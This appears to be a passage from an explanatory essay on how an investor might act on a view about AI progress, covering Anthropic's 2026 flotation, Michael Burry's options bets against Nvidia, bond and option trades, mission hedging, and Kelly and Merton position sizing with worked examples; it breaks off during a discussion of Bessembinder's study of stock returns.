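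Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market resembled this model. About 6% of its shares could trade freely, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains* reports that the investor Dan Niles tried to short the shares on their first day, when they were up about 30%, and again the next morning, but found none to borrow either time. If he had shorted them at about $108, he would have been up by nearly a third on 25 November, when the price touched $73.85, and down by about 17% on 4 December. If his fund's clients had looked only at the December loss, they might have concluded that he was wrong.

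*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong) predicts that prices drop when the lock-ups that stop insiders from selling their shares expire. (Hedge funds also use the term "lock-up" for limits on when clients can withdraw money.) Small holders of Anthropic shares can begin to sell on 15 December, but index funds will be buying at around the same time, so the effect will be hard to see. Spring 2027 will be a better test, because about 22% of the locked shares could be free by early May, according to Gulf News.

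The wider evidence for Miller's argument is mixed. If optimists set prices, the shares that investors disagree about most should be overpriced and earn poor returns later. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, measured disagreement among analysts and found instead that more disagreement went with higher returns. Miller's argument should also matter little for shares that are easy to borrow, as most large companies' shares are. It is therefore a plausible explanation for part of Anthropic's price in November 2026, but a poor one for Nvidia's in September. It also cannot explain why the dot-com hedge funds bought technology shares when they could have stayed out of them.

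### Obstacles particular to AI

For years, most investors could not trade shares in the leading AI laboratories. Before Anthropic's flotation, those betting on its value had to use poor substitutes. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* describes one from May 2026, a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid that tracked estimates of the company's valuation without delivering any shares. Optimists were so keen that they paid pessimists more than 15% of the size of their positions over 48 hours one weekend. Even so, the contract implied a valuation of $1.06 trillion, about 14% above the estimate it was supposed to track. Outstanding contracts totalled only $7.5 million, too little to be good evidence of the value of a company that size. The pessimists may not have been better informed, since the stock market valued Anthropic more highly in November.

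The people who know most about unreleased models often cannot use that knowledge to trade. Securities law generally bars employees from trading their company's shares on important confidential information. An Anthropic researcher who had read the passages that the company removed from METR's report in November probably could not have bought its shares on that basis. Lock-ups also delay the effect of bad news on prices, because they limit how much pessimistic insiders can sell. Anthropic's employees and directors could sell only up to a tenth of their locked-up shares from the first day, and its co-founders have to keep most of theirs for a year. Employees can still leave and invest on their general judgement of where AI is heading, which is not confidential. Prices should therefore reflect insiders' broad views sooner than specific facts about the next model.

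An investor with a clear view of the early 2030s may also find nobody to trade with. In 2023, one investor who expected higher short-term interest rates spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract for December 2032, lowering his price as he went, before selling one that expired in September 2029 instead. Long-term bonds are far easier to trade, but their prices also depend on inflation and government borrowing.

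Traders may also have little reason to study the question. A commenter on an appendix to Chow and colleagues' original forum post argued that funds pay analysts to find shares that will rise, not to work out whether the world has a 1% or 10% chance of ending so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings. If so, share prices may reflect expectations about AI better than interest rates do, even though interest rates are easier to interpret in theory.

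### A bet that pays when money is useless

Chow and colleagues' argument from real interest rates, first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that informed investors would push rates up if they expected transformative AI soon. A forum member replied that such investors have no reason to do so. If transformative AI brings either extinction or enormous wealth for everyone, as he accepted for the sake of argument, an investor who bets on it and wins will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter.

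He illustrated this with a machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on that day gets nothing of value from it, so nobody will pay for it the day before. Earlier potential buyers can foresee this, so its price is zero from the start. By contrast, patient investors will pay for an ordinary investment today even if the payoff is far away.

Informed investors could instead spend their savings while they still can, which would also push rates up if enough of them did it, but they are too few. For example, an investor might have $5 million to spend over 50 years and think there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five. With log utility and no interest, she should spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years instead of $100,000, and about $91,000 a year after that if the world survives. The world saves at least $25 trillion a year. To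 reduce that by 1%, at least three million people this rich would have to share her belief and act on it. The forum member concluded that interest rates reflect the views of well-off consumers more than those of the best-informed investors.

The usual reply is that a trader can profit before AI arrives, as soon as other investors come to share her view and the price moves. In the earlier worked example, a 20% chance of explosive growth raised the 30-year real yield from 3.0% to 3.7%. If investors had seen no chance of explosive growth and came to see a 20% chance, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would fall by about 20%, and a trader who had sold it short would gain about that much. If the position costs her 1% a year and she can hold it for three years, she needs a better than 15% chance that investors will change their minds in that time to expect a profit.

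They also have to change their minds early enough for her to enjoy the money. If most people start to believe in transformative AI only a month before it arrives, she will have little use for her profit. The forum member thought this could easily happen, because rates would move only once a very large number of consumers were convinced.

For bonds, the weakest part of the reply is the assumption that belief in AI raises yields. Yields have tended to fall around major model releases, and many people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would lower yields. Each ten-basis-point fall would cost someone shorting a 30-year bond about 3%, even if she was right about the technology. Long-term real yields have risen a great deal since the end of 2022, so investors who bet on higher rates then could have made money, but AI probably explains little of that rise.

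The reply works much better for shares. Another forum member noted that investors who expected rapid progress had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Each advance raised expected AI sales, and therefore the value of these companies, long before anything transformative happened. Investors can make such gains even if AI eventually wipes out every shareholder, as long as enough investors believe in the meantime that ownership will keep its value. He also thought that property might well survive, because a government that wants to build advanced AI needs chips and talent and so has reason to make credible promises to the people who supply them.

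The first forum member agreed with this. He had adopted the narrow definition of transformative AI only to test the argument about rates, and thought it more realistic that savings would still matter in some futures. His objection therefore weakens the inferences we can draw from bond yields, but does not make investing on a forecast of AI progress pointless.

### The case for trusting the price

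These obstacles explain how a price could stay wrong, but they don't show that a particular price is wrong or that a particular investor knows better. Active investors as a group earn roughly what the market earns before fees, because together they own it, and less after fees. The hedge funds that did well in technology shares between 1998 and 2000 showed no significant skill elsewhere. Their holdings of other Nasdaq shares beat similar shares by about 0.6% a quarter, and their holdings on the older exchanges did so by 0.2%, both well within the range of chance.

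A rich investor's record can also mislead. Scheinkman and Xiong describe a model by Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield in which moderately overoptimistic traders can survive in the long run because they take more risk and so earn higher returns. After several good years for AI shares, we should expect many wealthy AI optimists, whether or not their forecasts were good.

Even investors who research carefully can overpay because of the winner's curse. *Ed Miller's Curse* (2010) recounts how oil company engineers noticed in 1971 that the winner of an auction for drilling rights had most likely overestimated the amount of oil. Similarly, an investor who values fifty AI companies and buys the one that looks cheapest has most likely overestimated its value, because her choice favors companies she has overvalued as well as those the market has undervalued.

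We can estimate how much to discount such a finding. Suppose that market prices typically miss the true value by 10% and her estimates typically miss it by 20%, with independent errors that follow bell curves. If a share looks 40% too cheap to her, her best guess of the true gap is

40% × 10²/(10² + 20²) = 8%

Trading costs and taxes could use up much of that. Her discount should be smaller if her estimates are better than this, but estimates of AI companies are unlikely to be very precise, given the sevenfold range in Anthropic's required revenue.

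Scheinkman and Xiong discuss no-trade theorems, which show that if all investors are rational and started out with the same beliefs, private information alone gives them no reason to trade. An offer to sell would suggest to the buyer that the seller may know something bad about the asset. An investor who thinks she has found a bargain should therefore ask who is selling it to her and why.

| Trade | Who may be on the other side | Why they may trade anyway | What they may know better |
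|---|---|---|---|
| Buying Anthropic shares in mid-December 2026 | Employees and early investors | Most of their wealth is in one company | Customers, costs and unreleased models |
| Selling Anthropic shares when it joins the Nasdaq 100 | Index funds | They have to match the index | Probably nothing |
| Buying chip shares after a crash | Funds that borrowed too much | Their lenders want repayment | Perhaps the companies' accounts |
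| Selling long-term TIPS short | Pension funds | They owe pensions that rise with prices | Inflation and interest rates |

An index fund is an unusually good counterparty because it buys without judging the price. But if other traders have already bought shares to resell to the fund, little profit is left for later traders. An investor who has studied AI may well know more about it than a pension fund that buys TIPS, which probably has no view on AI. But a buyer that ignores AI won't trade differently when AI improves, so a short seller still needs someone else to move the price.

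## The trades open to an investor who disagrees

To profit from disagreeing with the market about AI, an investor must disagree about something that affects the price of an asset she can buy or sell. She also needs a reason to expect that price to move while she holds the position. If she expects AI to transform the economy by 2032 and other investors expect the same, the price of chip shares already reflects that expectation. If other investors don't expect it and won't change their minds before 2032, an option that expires in 2028 won't help her.

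Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the AI fund Situational Awareness, has made a forecast that meets both conditions. He expects Anthropic's revenue run-rate to reach $780 billion by the end of 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Why AI Wiz Turned Hedge Fund Manager Leopold Aschenbrenner is Bearish* (2026). If the run-rate grew steadily to that level from October's $81 billion, Anthropic would take in about $340 billion during 2027, more than twice the highest of the 13 analysts' estimates. Within about a year, investors will be able to tell from Anthropic's quarterly results whether he or the analysts are closer.

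### Owning shares

A fund that holds the whole stock market costs very little and does not require its owner to pick winners. It owns shares in both Nvidia and its customers, so if Nvidia has to cut its prices, the fund's owner still benefits from the savings those customers keep. The owner only needs to believe that listed companies as a group will keep more profit than their share prices imply.

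An S&P 500 index fund is still a large position in AI, because AI-related companies made up almost half of the index's value in September 2026. An investor who thinks AI shares are too expensive therefore has to sell part of her index fund to act on that view. The index fell far less than chip shares in autumn 2026, so an index fund limits the losses of an investor who is too optimistic about AI.

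Chip and power companies earn money when data centres are built and run, whichever AI lab succeeds. A buyer of chip shares has to believe that spending on data centres will exceed investors' already high expectations. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled over the year to its latest quarter and the company raised its growth forecast, yet its shares fell sharply that week. Power companies have more customers outside AI, so they should lose less if data-centre plans shrink. They may also gain less, because regulators limit what many of them can charge.

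Anthropic's shares are a narrower bet that a leading lab can stay far enough ahead to charge high prices. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the 4 December price of about $126 would require roughly $610 billion of revenue in 2030. Labs and chipmakers can also gain at each other's expense, since cheaper chips would cut Anthropic's largest cost. Aschenbrenner is very optimistic about AI labs but thinks most AI companies will lose most of their value. An investor who shares his view of the technology could still lose a lot of money in a fund of AI shares.

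### Selling shares short

A short seller who sells a borrowed share at $100 and buys it back at $60 makes $40, minus a lending fee and any dividends she owes the lender. If the price rises to $250, she loses $150. Her possible loss has no limit, and her position grows as the price rises.

An AI optimist might short companies whose products or staff AI could replace, such as sellers of routine software or outsourced office work. She needs to believe that these companies will lose customers faster than other investors expect. If investors already expect a collapse, even a slow decline could make the shares rise. Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, is pessimistic about AI shares and owns shares in Adobe, whose Photoshop software competes with AI image generators.

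An investor who shorts companies threatened by AI can remove most of the effect of the overall market by also buying an index fund. With $10,000 in each position, she makes money if those companies do worse than the index, even if both rise.

A pessimist can short AI companies. By August 2026, Michael Burry's short positions in shares exceeded 21% of his portfolio, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Buys NVDA Calls As A ‘Hedge’*. Nvidia had risen more than 12% since the start of the year, and Burry bought Nvidia call options to limit his losses if the company's results pushed the price up further. He admitted his record with such hedges was not great.

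### Call options

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The premium she pays for this right is the most she can lose.

Suppose a share costs $100 and a call with a strike of $200 costs $5. If the share is at $300 when the option expires, the owner can buy at $200, sell at $300 and collect $100. An investor who sees a 15% chance of this, and expects the share to stay below $200 otherwise, has an expected payoff of

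0.15 × $100 = $15

That is three times her stake, but she loses the whole stake 85% of the time. Even if she made five independent bets like this, she would have a 44% chance of losing every one.

If the option paid out only when the share reached $300, a $5 premium would be fair at a 5% probability, ignoring interest and risk. She therefore has to be right that the probability is higher than 5%, and right about the date. If the share reaches $300 a month after the option expires, she gets nothing, while someone who bought the share triples their money.

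Options also cost more when other traders expect large price moves. Before Nvidia's November results, Burry considered buying a straddle, which combines a call and a put with the same strike and pays if the share price moves far enough in either direction. He thought the options might be too expensive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Holds NVDA Puts Into Earnings, But Sees A Retail-Fueled Rally*. An investor who correctly predicts a big move can still lose money on a straddle if the options were priced for a bigger one.

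### Put options and Michael Burry's bet against Nvidia

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at the strike price, so it gains value when the share price falls. It suits a pessimist who wants to limit her loss to the premium. But like a call, it expires, so she may have to buy several in succession before the price falls.

Burry's bet became public in November 2025, when a regulatory filing showed that his fund held puts on 1 million Nvidia shares and about 5 million shares of the software company Palantir. The Nvidia shares were worth $187 million and the Palantir shares $912 million. Such filings leave out the strike price, the expiry date and what the investor paid, as Sherwood News pointed out. Several headlines gave the $912 million as the size of his bet. According to Asianet Newsable, he paid $1.84 a share for 50,000 Palantir contracts, each covering 100 shares, or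 $9.2 million in total.

The Nvidia puts had a strike of $110, ran until December 2027 and cost about $10 million, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Big Short -guru teki rohkean miljardivedon Nvidiaa vastaan* (2026), a Finnish report from April. They would break even at expiry with the share at $100. Because the puts cover 1 million shares, they can pay at most $110 million, not the hundreds of millions of dollars that the report suggests a 70% fall would earn. A 70% fall from the April price of $208 would pay about $48 million, almost five times the cost.

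Burry chose Nvidia because its value depends almost entirely on AI, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have other large businesses. He compares it with Cisco, which made the equipment that connected the early internet. Cisco committed to buying enough parts for 50% growth a year. When its customers stopped spending in 2001, it had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. Nvidia's purchase commitments grew from $16.1 billion to $95.2 billion in a year. According to The Indian Express (2026), Burry also argues that AI's final customers spend very little and that suppliers finance most of Nvidia's buyers. Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page rebuttal.

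A put can make money before the share falls to the strike. Barchart's *As Michael Burry Adds to His Nvidia Puts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, with Nvidia at about $196, Burry paid $3.30 a share for puts with a strike of $115 that expired in January 2027. On 20 November, Nvidia closed at $125.53, so exercising the puts that day would have meant selling below the market price. But there was now a real chance that the share would fall below $115 by January. Assuming volatility of 80% a year, the standard option-pricing formula values the puts at about $10 a share, three times what Burry paid.

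By October 2026, Burry had moved most of his bet to puts on the Nasdaq 100 index and on a fund of chip shares. The table shows his main trades in November.

| Date | News about Nvidia | Burry's trades |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Chief executive Jensen Huang resigns | Doubles his Nasdaq 100 puts |
| 20 November | Shares fall 14% to $125.53 | Sells three quarters of his Nvidia puts, all his chip-fund puts and half his Nasdaq 100 puts, and buys Nvidia calls |
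| 23 November | Huang returns and shares rise 31% to $165.05 | |
| 25 November | | Reports selling the rest of his Nasdaq 100 puts |
| 30 November | | Says he is short ten large companies, including Apple and JPMorgan |

By 25 November, Burry's only remaining puts were on Palantir and the insurer MetLife, and his Nvidia calls had doubled in value (Kumaresan, *Michael Burry Sells Remaining Nasdaq-100 Puts, Eyes Fresh Nvidia Short Near $200*). He called himself "temporarily almost entirely long" and held about a quarter of his portfolio in cash (NDTV Profit, *The Man Who Called the 2008 Crash Has Turned Bullish*, 2026). He plans to bet against Nvidia again when its share price nears $200.

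On 3 December, finanzen.at's *Michael Burry Nailed the Nvidia Short* (2026) still described Burry as betting on rising prices apart from the two sets of puts. It left out the ten short positions he had announced three days earlier. AskTraders' *Michael Burry Says He Is Short Apple, JPMorgan and Other 'Safe' Stocks* notes that no filing confirms those positions. Burry closed his fund in November 2025, and most of what outsiders know about his trades since then comes from his own newsletter. Outsiders cannot calculate his total profit without knowing how much he spent on options that lost money.

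He sold most of his puts at a very good time, because Nvidia rose 31% on the next trading day, which would have wiped out much of their value. But the fall in Nvidia's shares does not confirm his argument about demand. Nvidia had just reported record revenue of $115.8 billion and a 109% rise in profit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Locks In Gains on Nvidia, Chipmaker ETF Puts*, and its shares fell amid the scandal around Huang, investigations into chip exports to China and wider doubts about AI spending. Burry expects chip companies' earnings to fall over the next couple of years, so his comparison with Cisco could still prove right.

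### Long bonds and fixed-rate loans

An investor who expects belief in AI to push up real interest rates can short long-term bonds. At a real yield of 2.7%, roughly the level of March 2026, a bond that makes one inflation-adjusted payment of $1 in thirty years is priced at e^(−0.027 × 30), or 44.5 cents. If the yield rises to 4.7%, the price falls about 45%, to e^(−0.047 × 30), or 24.4 cents, and an investor who has shorted $100 of these bonds makes $45 before costs. If the yield falls by two points instead, she loses $82.

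The trade is less profitable if the yield rises slowly. If the yield takes three years to reach 4.7%, the bond has 27 years left and costs 28.1 cents, a fall of 37%. Meanwhile, she earns interest on the cash from the sale but pays a fee to borrow the bond.

Chow and colleagues suggest exchange-traded funds as the simplest way for private investors to make this bet. They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund of long-term TIPS by 60%. They multiply the rise by the fund's duration of 20 years, a method that overstates large losses. The same rise would cut the value of a single payment due in 20 years by 45%.

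Other funds short bonds for the investor, and some aim for two or three times the opposite of the bonds' daily return. These can lose money even if bond prices end up where they started. If bonds fall 10% one day and recover fully the next, a triple short fund gains 30% and then loses a third, leaving it down 13%. The short funds on Chow and colleagues' list bet against ordinary Treasuries, so their returns depend on inflation as well as real rates.

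The investor must also believe that expectations of AI progress raise yields, but the evidence from model releases suggests they lower them. If she instead expects AI to make workers save more because they fear for their jobs, she would buy long-term bonds.

Borrowing at a fixed rate is another way to bet on higher rates. A household with a thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage gains if rates rise, because it keeps paying the old rate. Unlike a short seller's broker, the lender usually can't demand more collateral when the market moves, as long as the household keeps up its payments.

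A loan can also make sense for someone who fears extinction. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a person thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5, and borrowing is attractive at any interest rate below 100%. She benefits by spending the money now, so other investors don't have to change their minds before the catastrophe. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who believe in short timelines could borrow to fund AI safety work.

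But few people can borrow at close to the government's rate, and a borrower who is wrong about extinction still has to repay. A large loan is particularly risky for someone who thinks AI may take her job.

### Cash

Cash suits an investor who thinks most assets are too expensive or has no view that differs from the market's. It earns short-term interest and lets her buy when others have to sell. Its main drawback is the gains she misses. Investors who sold chip shares at the end of 2025 avoided the crash of autumn 2026 but would have done better to keep the shares. To benefit from being in cash, an investor also has to buy back at a lower price.

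### Four possible outcomes

The table shows how each position would probably do if investors came to expect one of four futures they do not expect now. "Catastrophe" means human extinction.

| Position | Fast growth, AI firms keep the profits | Fast growth, competition or taxes take the profits | Slow progress | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index | Gains | Uncertain: AI firms lose, their customers may gain | Loses on its AI shares | Worthless |
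| Chip and power firms | Gain a lot | Gain while building continues, then may lose | Chip firms lose heavily, power firms less | Worthless |
| AI labs | Gain most | Lose heavily | Lose heavily | Worthless |
| Short position in firms AI may displace | Gains | Gains | Loses | Helps only if prices fall beforehand |
| Calls on AI shares | Pay many times the premium | Probably expire worthless | Expire worthless | Worthless |
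| Puts on AI shares | Expire worthless | Gain if the fall comes in time | Gain if the fall comes in time | Help only if prices fall beforehand |
| Short position in long bonds | Gains if yields rise | Gains if yields rise | Probably loses | Helps only if yields rise beforehand |
| Fixed-rate borrowing | Gains if rates rise | Gains if rates rise | Costs interest | Borrower has spent the money and never repays |
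| Cash | Falls behind shares | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Worthless |

The first two columns differ only in who receives the gains, but that determines whether an owner of AI labs' shares makes a fortune or loses heavily. An investor who is confident about fast growth but not about who will profit from it is better off shorting displaced firms, because those short positions gain in both cases. A milder catastrophe, such as a war or a large AI-assisted cyberattack, would leave people alive to use their savings, so cash could be the best asset to own.

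### Protecting a wage

All the positions so far are bets that the price is wrong. A hedge is meant to provide money in situations where its owner would otherwise have too little, so she may hold one even if she thinks the price is right.

Suppose a translator earns $80,000 a year and sees a 25% chance that AI will cut this to $30,000. AI shares double if that happens and lose a third if it does not, so their expected return is zero. She puts $30,000 of her savings into them.

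| | AI takes much of her work (25%) | She keeps her work (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $30,000 | $80,000 | $67,500 |
| Wages plus gain or loss on shares | $60,000 | $70,000 | $67,500 |

The shares make the bad case much less painful, though they don't raise her average income. She might reasonably hold them even if she expected to lose a little money on average, as people do with home insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* shows that if many households buy AI shares for this reason, they can push up the price.

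The investment protects the translator only partly, because her gain replaces only part of one year's lost wages, and she may lose the same amount every year until she retires. If competition between labs makes translation almost free, she could lose her work and her investment at the same time.

AI share prices can also fall without making the translator's job any safer. Chip shares crashed in autumn 2026, though AI had not become any worse at translation. For an engineer at Nvidia, AI shares add to her risk, because her job and probably some of her savings already depend on the same industry. She should hold fewer of them than the average investor, even if she is optimistic about AI.

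### Mission hedging

A charity can have the same reason to hold AI shares. Brigitte Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) introduced the term "mission hedging" for investing in companies whose profits rise with the problem a foundation fights. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares so that it has more money if more people smoke.

In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, then learns both its returns and the size of the problem, and spends everything on reducing the problem. Let U be the good that one more dollar would do, and let r be the return of the objectionable share minus the return of the alternative. Moving a dollar into the share changes the expected good by

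E(U) × E(r) + cov(U, r)

The first part is the ordinary financial gain or loss. The second is positive if the share does well when the foundation most needs money.

Suppose a foundation that works on AI safety thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar does two units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. Keeping $100 in cash would then do 150 units of good on average. An AI share that gains 50% in the fast case and loses 50% in the slow one has the same average return as cash, but $100 invested in it would do 175 units on average. Even if the share gained only 30% in the fast case, and so lost 10% on average, the investment would do 155 units. But as the foundation buys more shares, an extra dollar does less good in the fast case, so it should not put everything into them.

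The example assumes that money does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons this can be true. Damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the benefit of a charity's work may grow with the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit, so it helps more people if more people smoke.

Neither reason clearly applies to AI safety. Fast progress makes the work more urgent but leaves less time to hire researchers and use their results. If AI arrives in two years, a donation received in the second year may achieve very little. A donor with shares in a private company may be unable to sell them in time.

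Money might also matter most if AI goes badly, which is different from AI going fast. The forum post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* discusses donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of them own AI shares, so they may be richest if AI goes smoothly and poorest when charities urgently need more money. The post's counterargument is that AI shares are most likely to fall if AI matters less than expected, in which case charities would need less, but its writer thinks the technical evidence makes this unlikely. In autumn 2026, AI shares crashed while AI research was making extraordinary progress, so donors who held them as a hedge against fast progress had less money when they wanted more.

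The most common objection to mission hedging is that it funds the outcome the investor fears. Roth Tran replies that someone who buys an existing share pays its previous owner, not the company. Extra demand can still raise the share price and make new funding cheaper for the company, but she finds little evidence of a meaningful effect unless investors act on a very large scale. In one model she cites, environmentally minded investors must account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting company before it switches to cleaner technology.

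Her reply works better for Nvidia than for an AI lab. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November flotation, and investors who bought the new shares gave it money to spend on AI. Labs also pay their staff partly in shares, so a higher share price helps them hire. A foundation worried about helping labs in these ways could instead buy shares in a company further from AI development, though Roth Tran warns that such substitutes are usually weaker hedges.

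The investment can also damage a charity's reputation or judgement. A foundation that profits from rapid AI progress may become slower to support rules that would delay it, and donors may suspect this, rightly or wrongly. Roth Tran found that 64% of private US foundations received no donations in 2011, so they had no donors to lose that year, but many AI safety charities rely on continual fundraising. According to the American Economic Association (2019), she recommends mission hedging only for foundations with a specific cause. A university with broad educational aims, for example, may have good reason to sell its oil shares.

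### Changes in saving and private bets

An investor can also act on her view of AI without trading or relying on market prices to move toward that view. She can save less if she expects riches or extinction, and more if she expects lower wages.

Saving less because one expects AI to make everyone rich is expensive if that expectation is wrong. A 40-year-old who saves $10,000 a year at a real return of 3% will have about $365,000 at 65. If she saves nothing for the first five years, she will have about $269,000. She could reduce the risk by continuing to save something while she works less or travels more, and she can return to her old plan if the evidence changes.

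Two people who disagree can bet privately on the exact question that interests them, such as growth in 2032 or the date when AI passes a particular test. This avoids the risk that AI succeeds while Nvidia's shares fall for an unrelated reason, but they have to agree on precise terms and trust each other to pay. No large market yet trades long-run economic growth, and Chow and colleagues have called for one, for example in bonds whose payments rise with GDP.

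A bet on extinction is possible if the pessimist receives her money first. For example, a sceptic could give her $100 today in return for a promise to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in ten years. At a real return of 3%, the sceptic could instead have turned his $100 into $134, so he expects to profit only if he thinks survival is more than 67% likely. The pessimist expects to gain if she puts the chance of extinction above about 33%. The sceptic also risks not being repaid, because someone who expects extinction may not keep enough money.

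## How large a position should be

An investor can be right about AI, choose a suitable trade and still lose most of her money because she put too much into it. Two rules give a starting point for sizing a position. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the first in 1956 for a gambler who receives tips over a noisy communication line. The economist Robert Merton derived the second in 1969 for an investor who divides her savings between shares and a riskless asset.

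### The Kelly rule

Gains and losses compound, so volatile returns leave an investor with less than her average return suggests. If her wealth rises 50% one year and falls 50% the next, she ends with 75% of what she started with, though her average return was zero. Volatility lowers her compound growth rate by roughly half the variance of her returns, because ln(1 + x) is approximately x − ½x² for a return of x.

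Suppose she keeps a share f of her wealth in AI shares and the rest in cash, and trades back to f whenever prices move. Let μ be her edge, the yearly return she expects from the shares above the interest on cash, and let σ be their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly returns. Her wealth then grows faster than cash by

G = fμ − ½f²σ²

The first term rises in proportion to f and the second with its square, so a larger position helps at first and eventually hurts. A slightly larger f changes growth by μ − fσ² per unit. Growth is highest where that is zero:

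f = μ/σ²

With an edge of 15% and volatility of 50%, the rule gives 0.15/0.5², or 60% of her wealth. Her wealth then grows 4.5 percentage points a year faster than cash over the long run. At 80% volatility, the figure used earlier to value Burry's Nvidia puts in November 2026, the rule gives only 23% for the same edge.

If the true edge is 7.5%, the first term for a 60% position falls to 4.5%, while the second stays at 4.5%. She bears the ups and downs of AI shares but earns no more than cash in the long run. The right position would have been 30%. The table shows other sizes.

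| Share of wealth in AI shares | Growth above cash, edge of 15% | Growth above cash, edge of 7.5% | Chance of ever losing half, edge of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 13% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 3.4% | −3.4% | 79% |
| 120% | 0.0% | −9.0% | 100% |

The last column measures losses relative to cash and assumes that prices move smoothly. Halving the Kelly position reduces the extra growth by a quarter but cuts the chance of losing half along the way from 50% to 13%. A position 1.5 times the Kelly size has the same growth as the half-sized one, but raises that chance to 79%.

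### Merton's rule

Paul Samuelson objected that not every investor should want the highest long-run growth rate. An investor who follows the Kelly rule, and is right about her 15% edge, still has a 32% chance of having less after ten years than if she had held cash. If she expects AI to change everything by 2032, she can't rely on the long run to catch up.

Merton's rule allows for this by multiplying the cost of variance by risk aversion, γ, the same number that set how quickly an extra dollar loses value in the formula for real interest rates. The investor chooses f to maximise fμ − ½γf²σ², which gives

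f = μ/(γσ²)

When γ is 1, this is the Kelly rule. With the same edge and volatility, the position is 30% of wealth when γ is 2 and 20% when it is 3. Someone who holds half the Kelly amount therefore behaves like an investor with a risk aversion of 2.

### Doubt about the forecast

In practice, an investor who is unsure of her edge should bet less than Kelly recommends, but uncertainty about the edge is not in itself a reason to do so. For a given position, growth rises linearly with the edge, so an investor with log utility who thinks the edge is equally likely to be zero or 30% should hold the same 60% position as one who is certain that it is 15%.

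Doubt matters more because her estimate is probably too high. Suppose 5 points of her 15% edge are the ordinary reward for holding shares, and the other 10 come from her belief that the market has underpriced AI. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, the true gap was probably only a fifth of the one the investor saw. If the same is true here, her 10 points shrink to 2, which reduces her edge to 7% and the Kelly position to 28%.

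Doubt also hurts anyone whose risk aversion is above 1, because a mistake about the edge repeats every year. If s is the standard deviation of her error and she holds the position for T years without learning anything new, Merton's rule becomes

f = μ/(γσ² + (γ − 1)s²T)

With a risk aversion of 3, an error of 10 percentage points and a ten-year horizon, a 15% edge justifies a position of 16% instead of 20%, and a 7% edge justifies about 7%. Her view of AI is as optimistic as before, but the two corrections reduce the position it seemed to justify from 60% of her wealth to about 7%.

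The inputs are too uncertain to treat 7% as exact. Holding too much can lose an investor most of their wealth, which is worse than the growth missed by holding too little, so it makes sense to err on the low side.

### How borrowing turns a correct view into a loss

A US broker may normally lend up to half the price of a new purchase of shares, so an investor with $100 can borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall 35%, to $130, she still owes $100 and has $30 left. That is 23% of the position, below the 25% that US rules require, so the broker can sell her shares to reduce the loan.

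At first the broker needs to sell only $10 of shares to get back to 25%. But if the price then falls another 10%, the broker has to sell $36 more, a third of the remaining shares. If the price later recovers completely, she has about $69 of her original $100, while an investor who bought the same shares without borrowing has lost nothing.

Shares with a volatility of 50% and an edge of 15% have a more than one in three chance of falling at least 35% below the purchase price at some point in the first year. Chip shares fell further than that in two months in autumn 2026. Under the Kelly rule, holding twice one's wealth in shares this volatile is right only with an edge of 50% a year. Such a position needs an edge above 25% to beat cash.

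Call options give a similar exposure without margin calls. Suppose a share costs $100. If volatility is 50% and we ignore interest, the standard pricing formula values a two-year call with a strike of $100 at about $28. An investor with $100 can buy two of them and keep about $45 in cash. The table compares her with two other investors who also start with $100. In every column the share first falls to $65.

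| Position | Reaches $300 within two years | Reaches $300 in the third year | Stays at $65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, no borrowing | $300 | $300 | $65 |
| Two shares, half borrowed, all sold at $65 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Two two-year calls and $45 in cash | $445 | $45 | $45 |

In the first two columns, the share tripled, as all three investors expected. The borrower still lost money because she could not keep her shares until the price rose, and the option buyer did well only if the rise came in time. The owner of one share gained regardless of the price's path or the date of the rise, so a modest position without borrowing suits someone who is much surer of where AI is going than of when it will get there.

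Option buyers can still bet too much. For a bet that wins b dollars per dollar staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake, the average growth of wealth is p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). The best stake is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

The call in the earlier example cost $5 and had a 15% chance of paying $100, so b is 19 and the formula gives a stake of 10.5% of wealth. At a probability of 10% the stake is 5.3%, and at 5% it is zero. If she staked 10.5% each time and lost five such bets in a row, she would have 57% of her money left.

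### The right technology and the wrong firm

An investor who is right about AI also has to own the companies that profit from it, and a small share of companies has produced most of US shareholders' gains. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 25,000 US companies listed between 1926 and 2016. The best 4% produced all the wealth that shareholders gained beyond what Treasury bills would have earned them, and 90 companies produced half of it. The other 96% together only matched Treasury bills.

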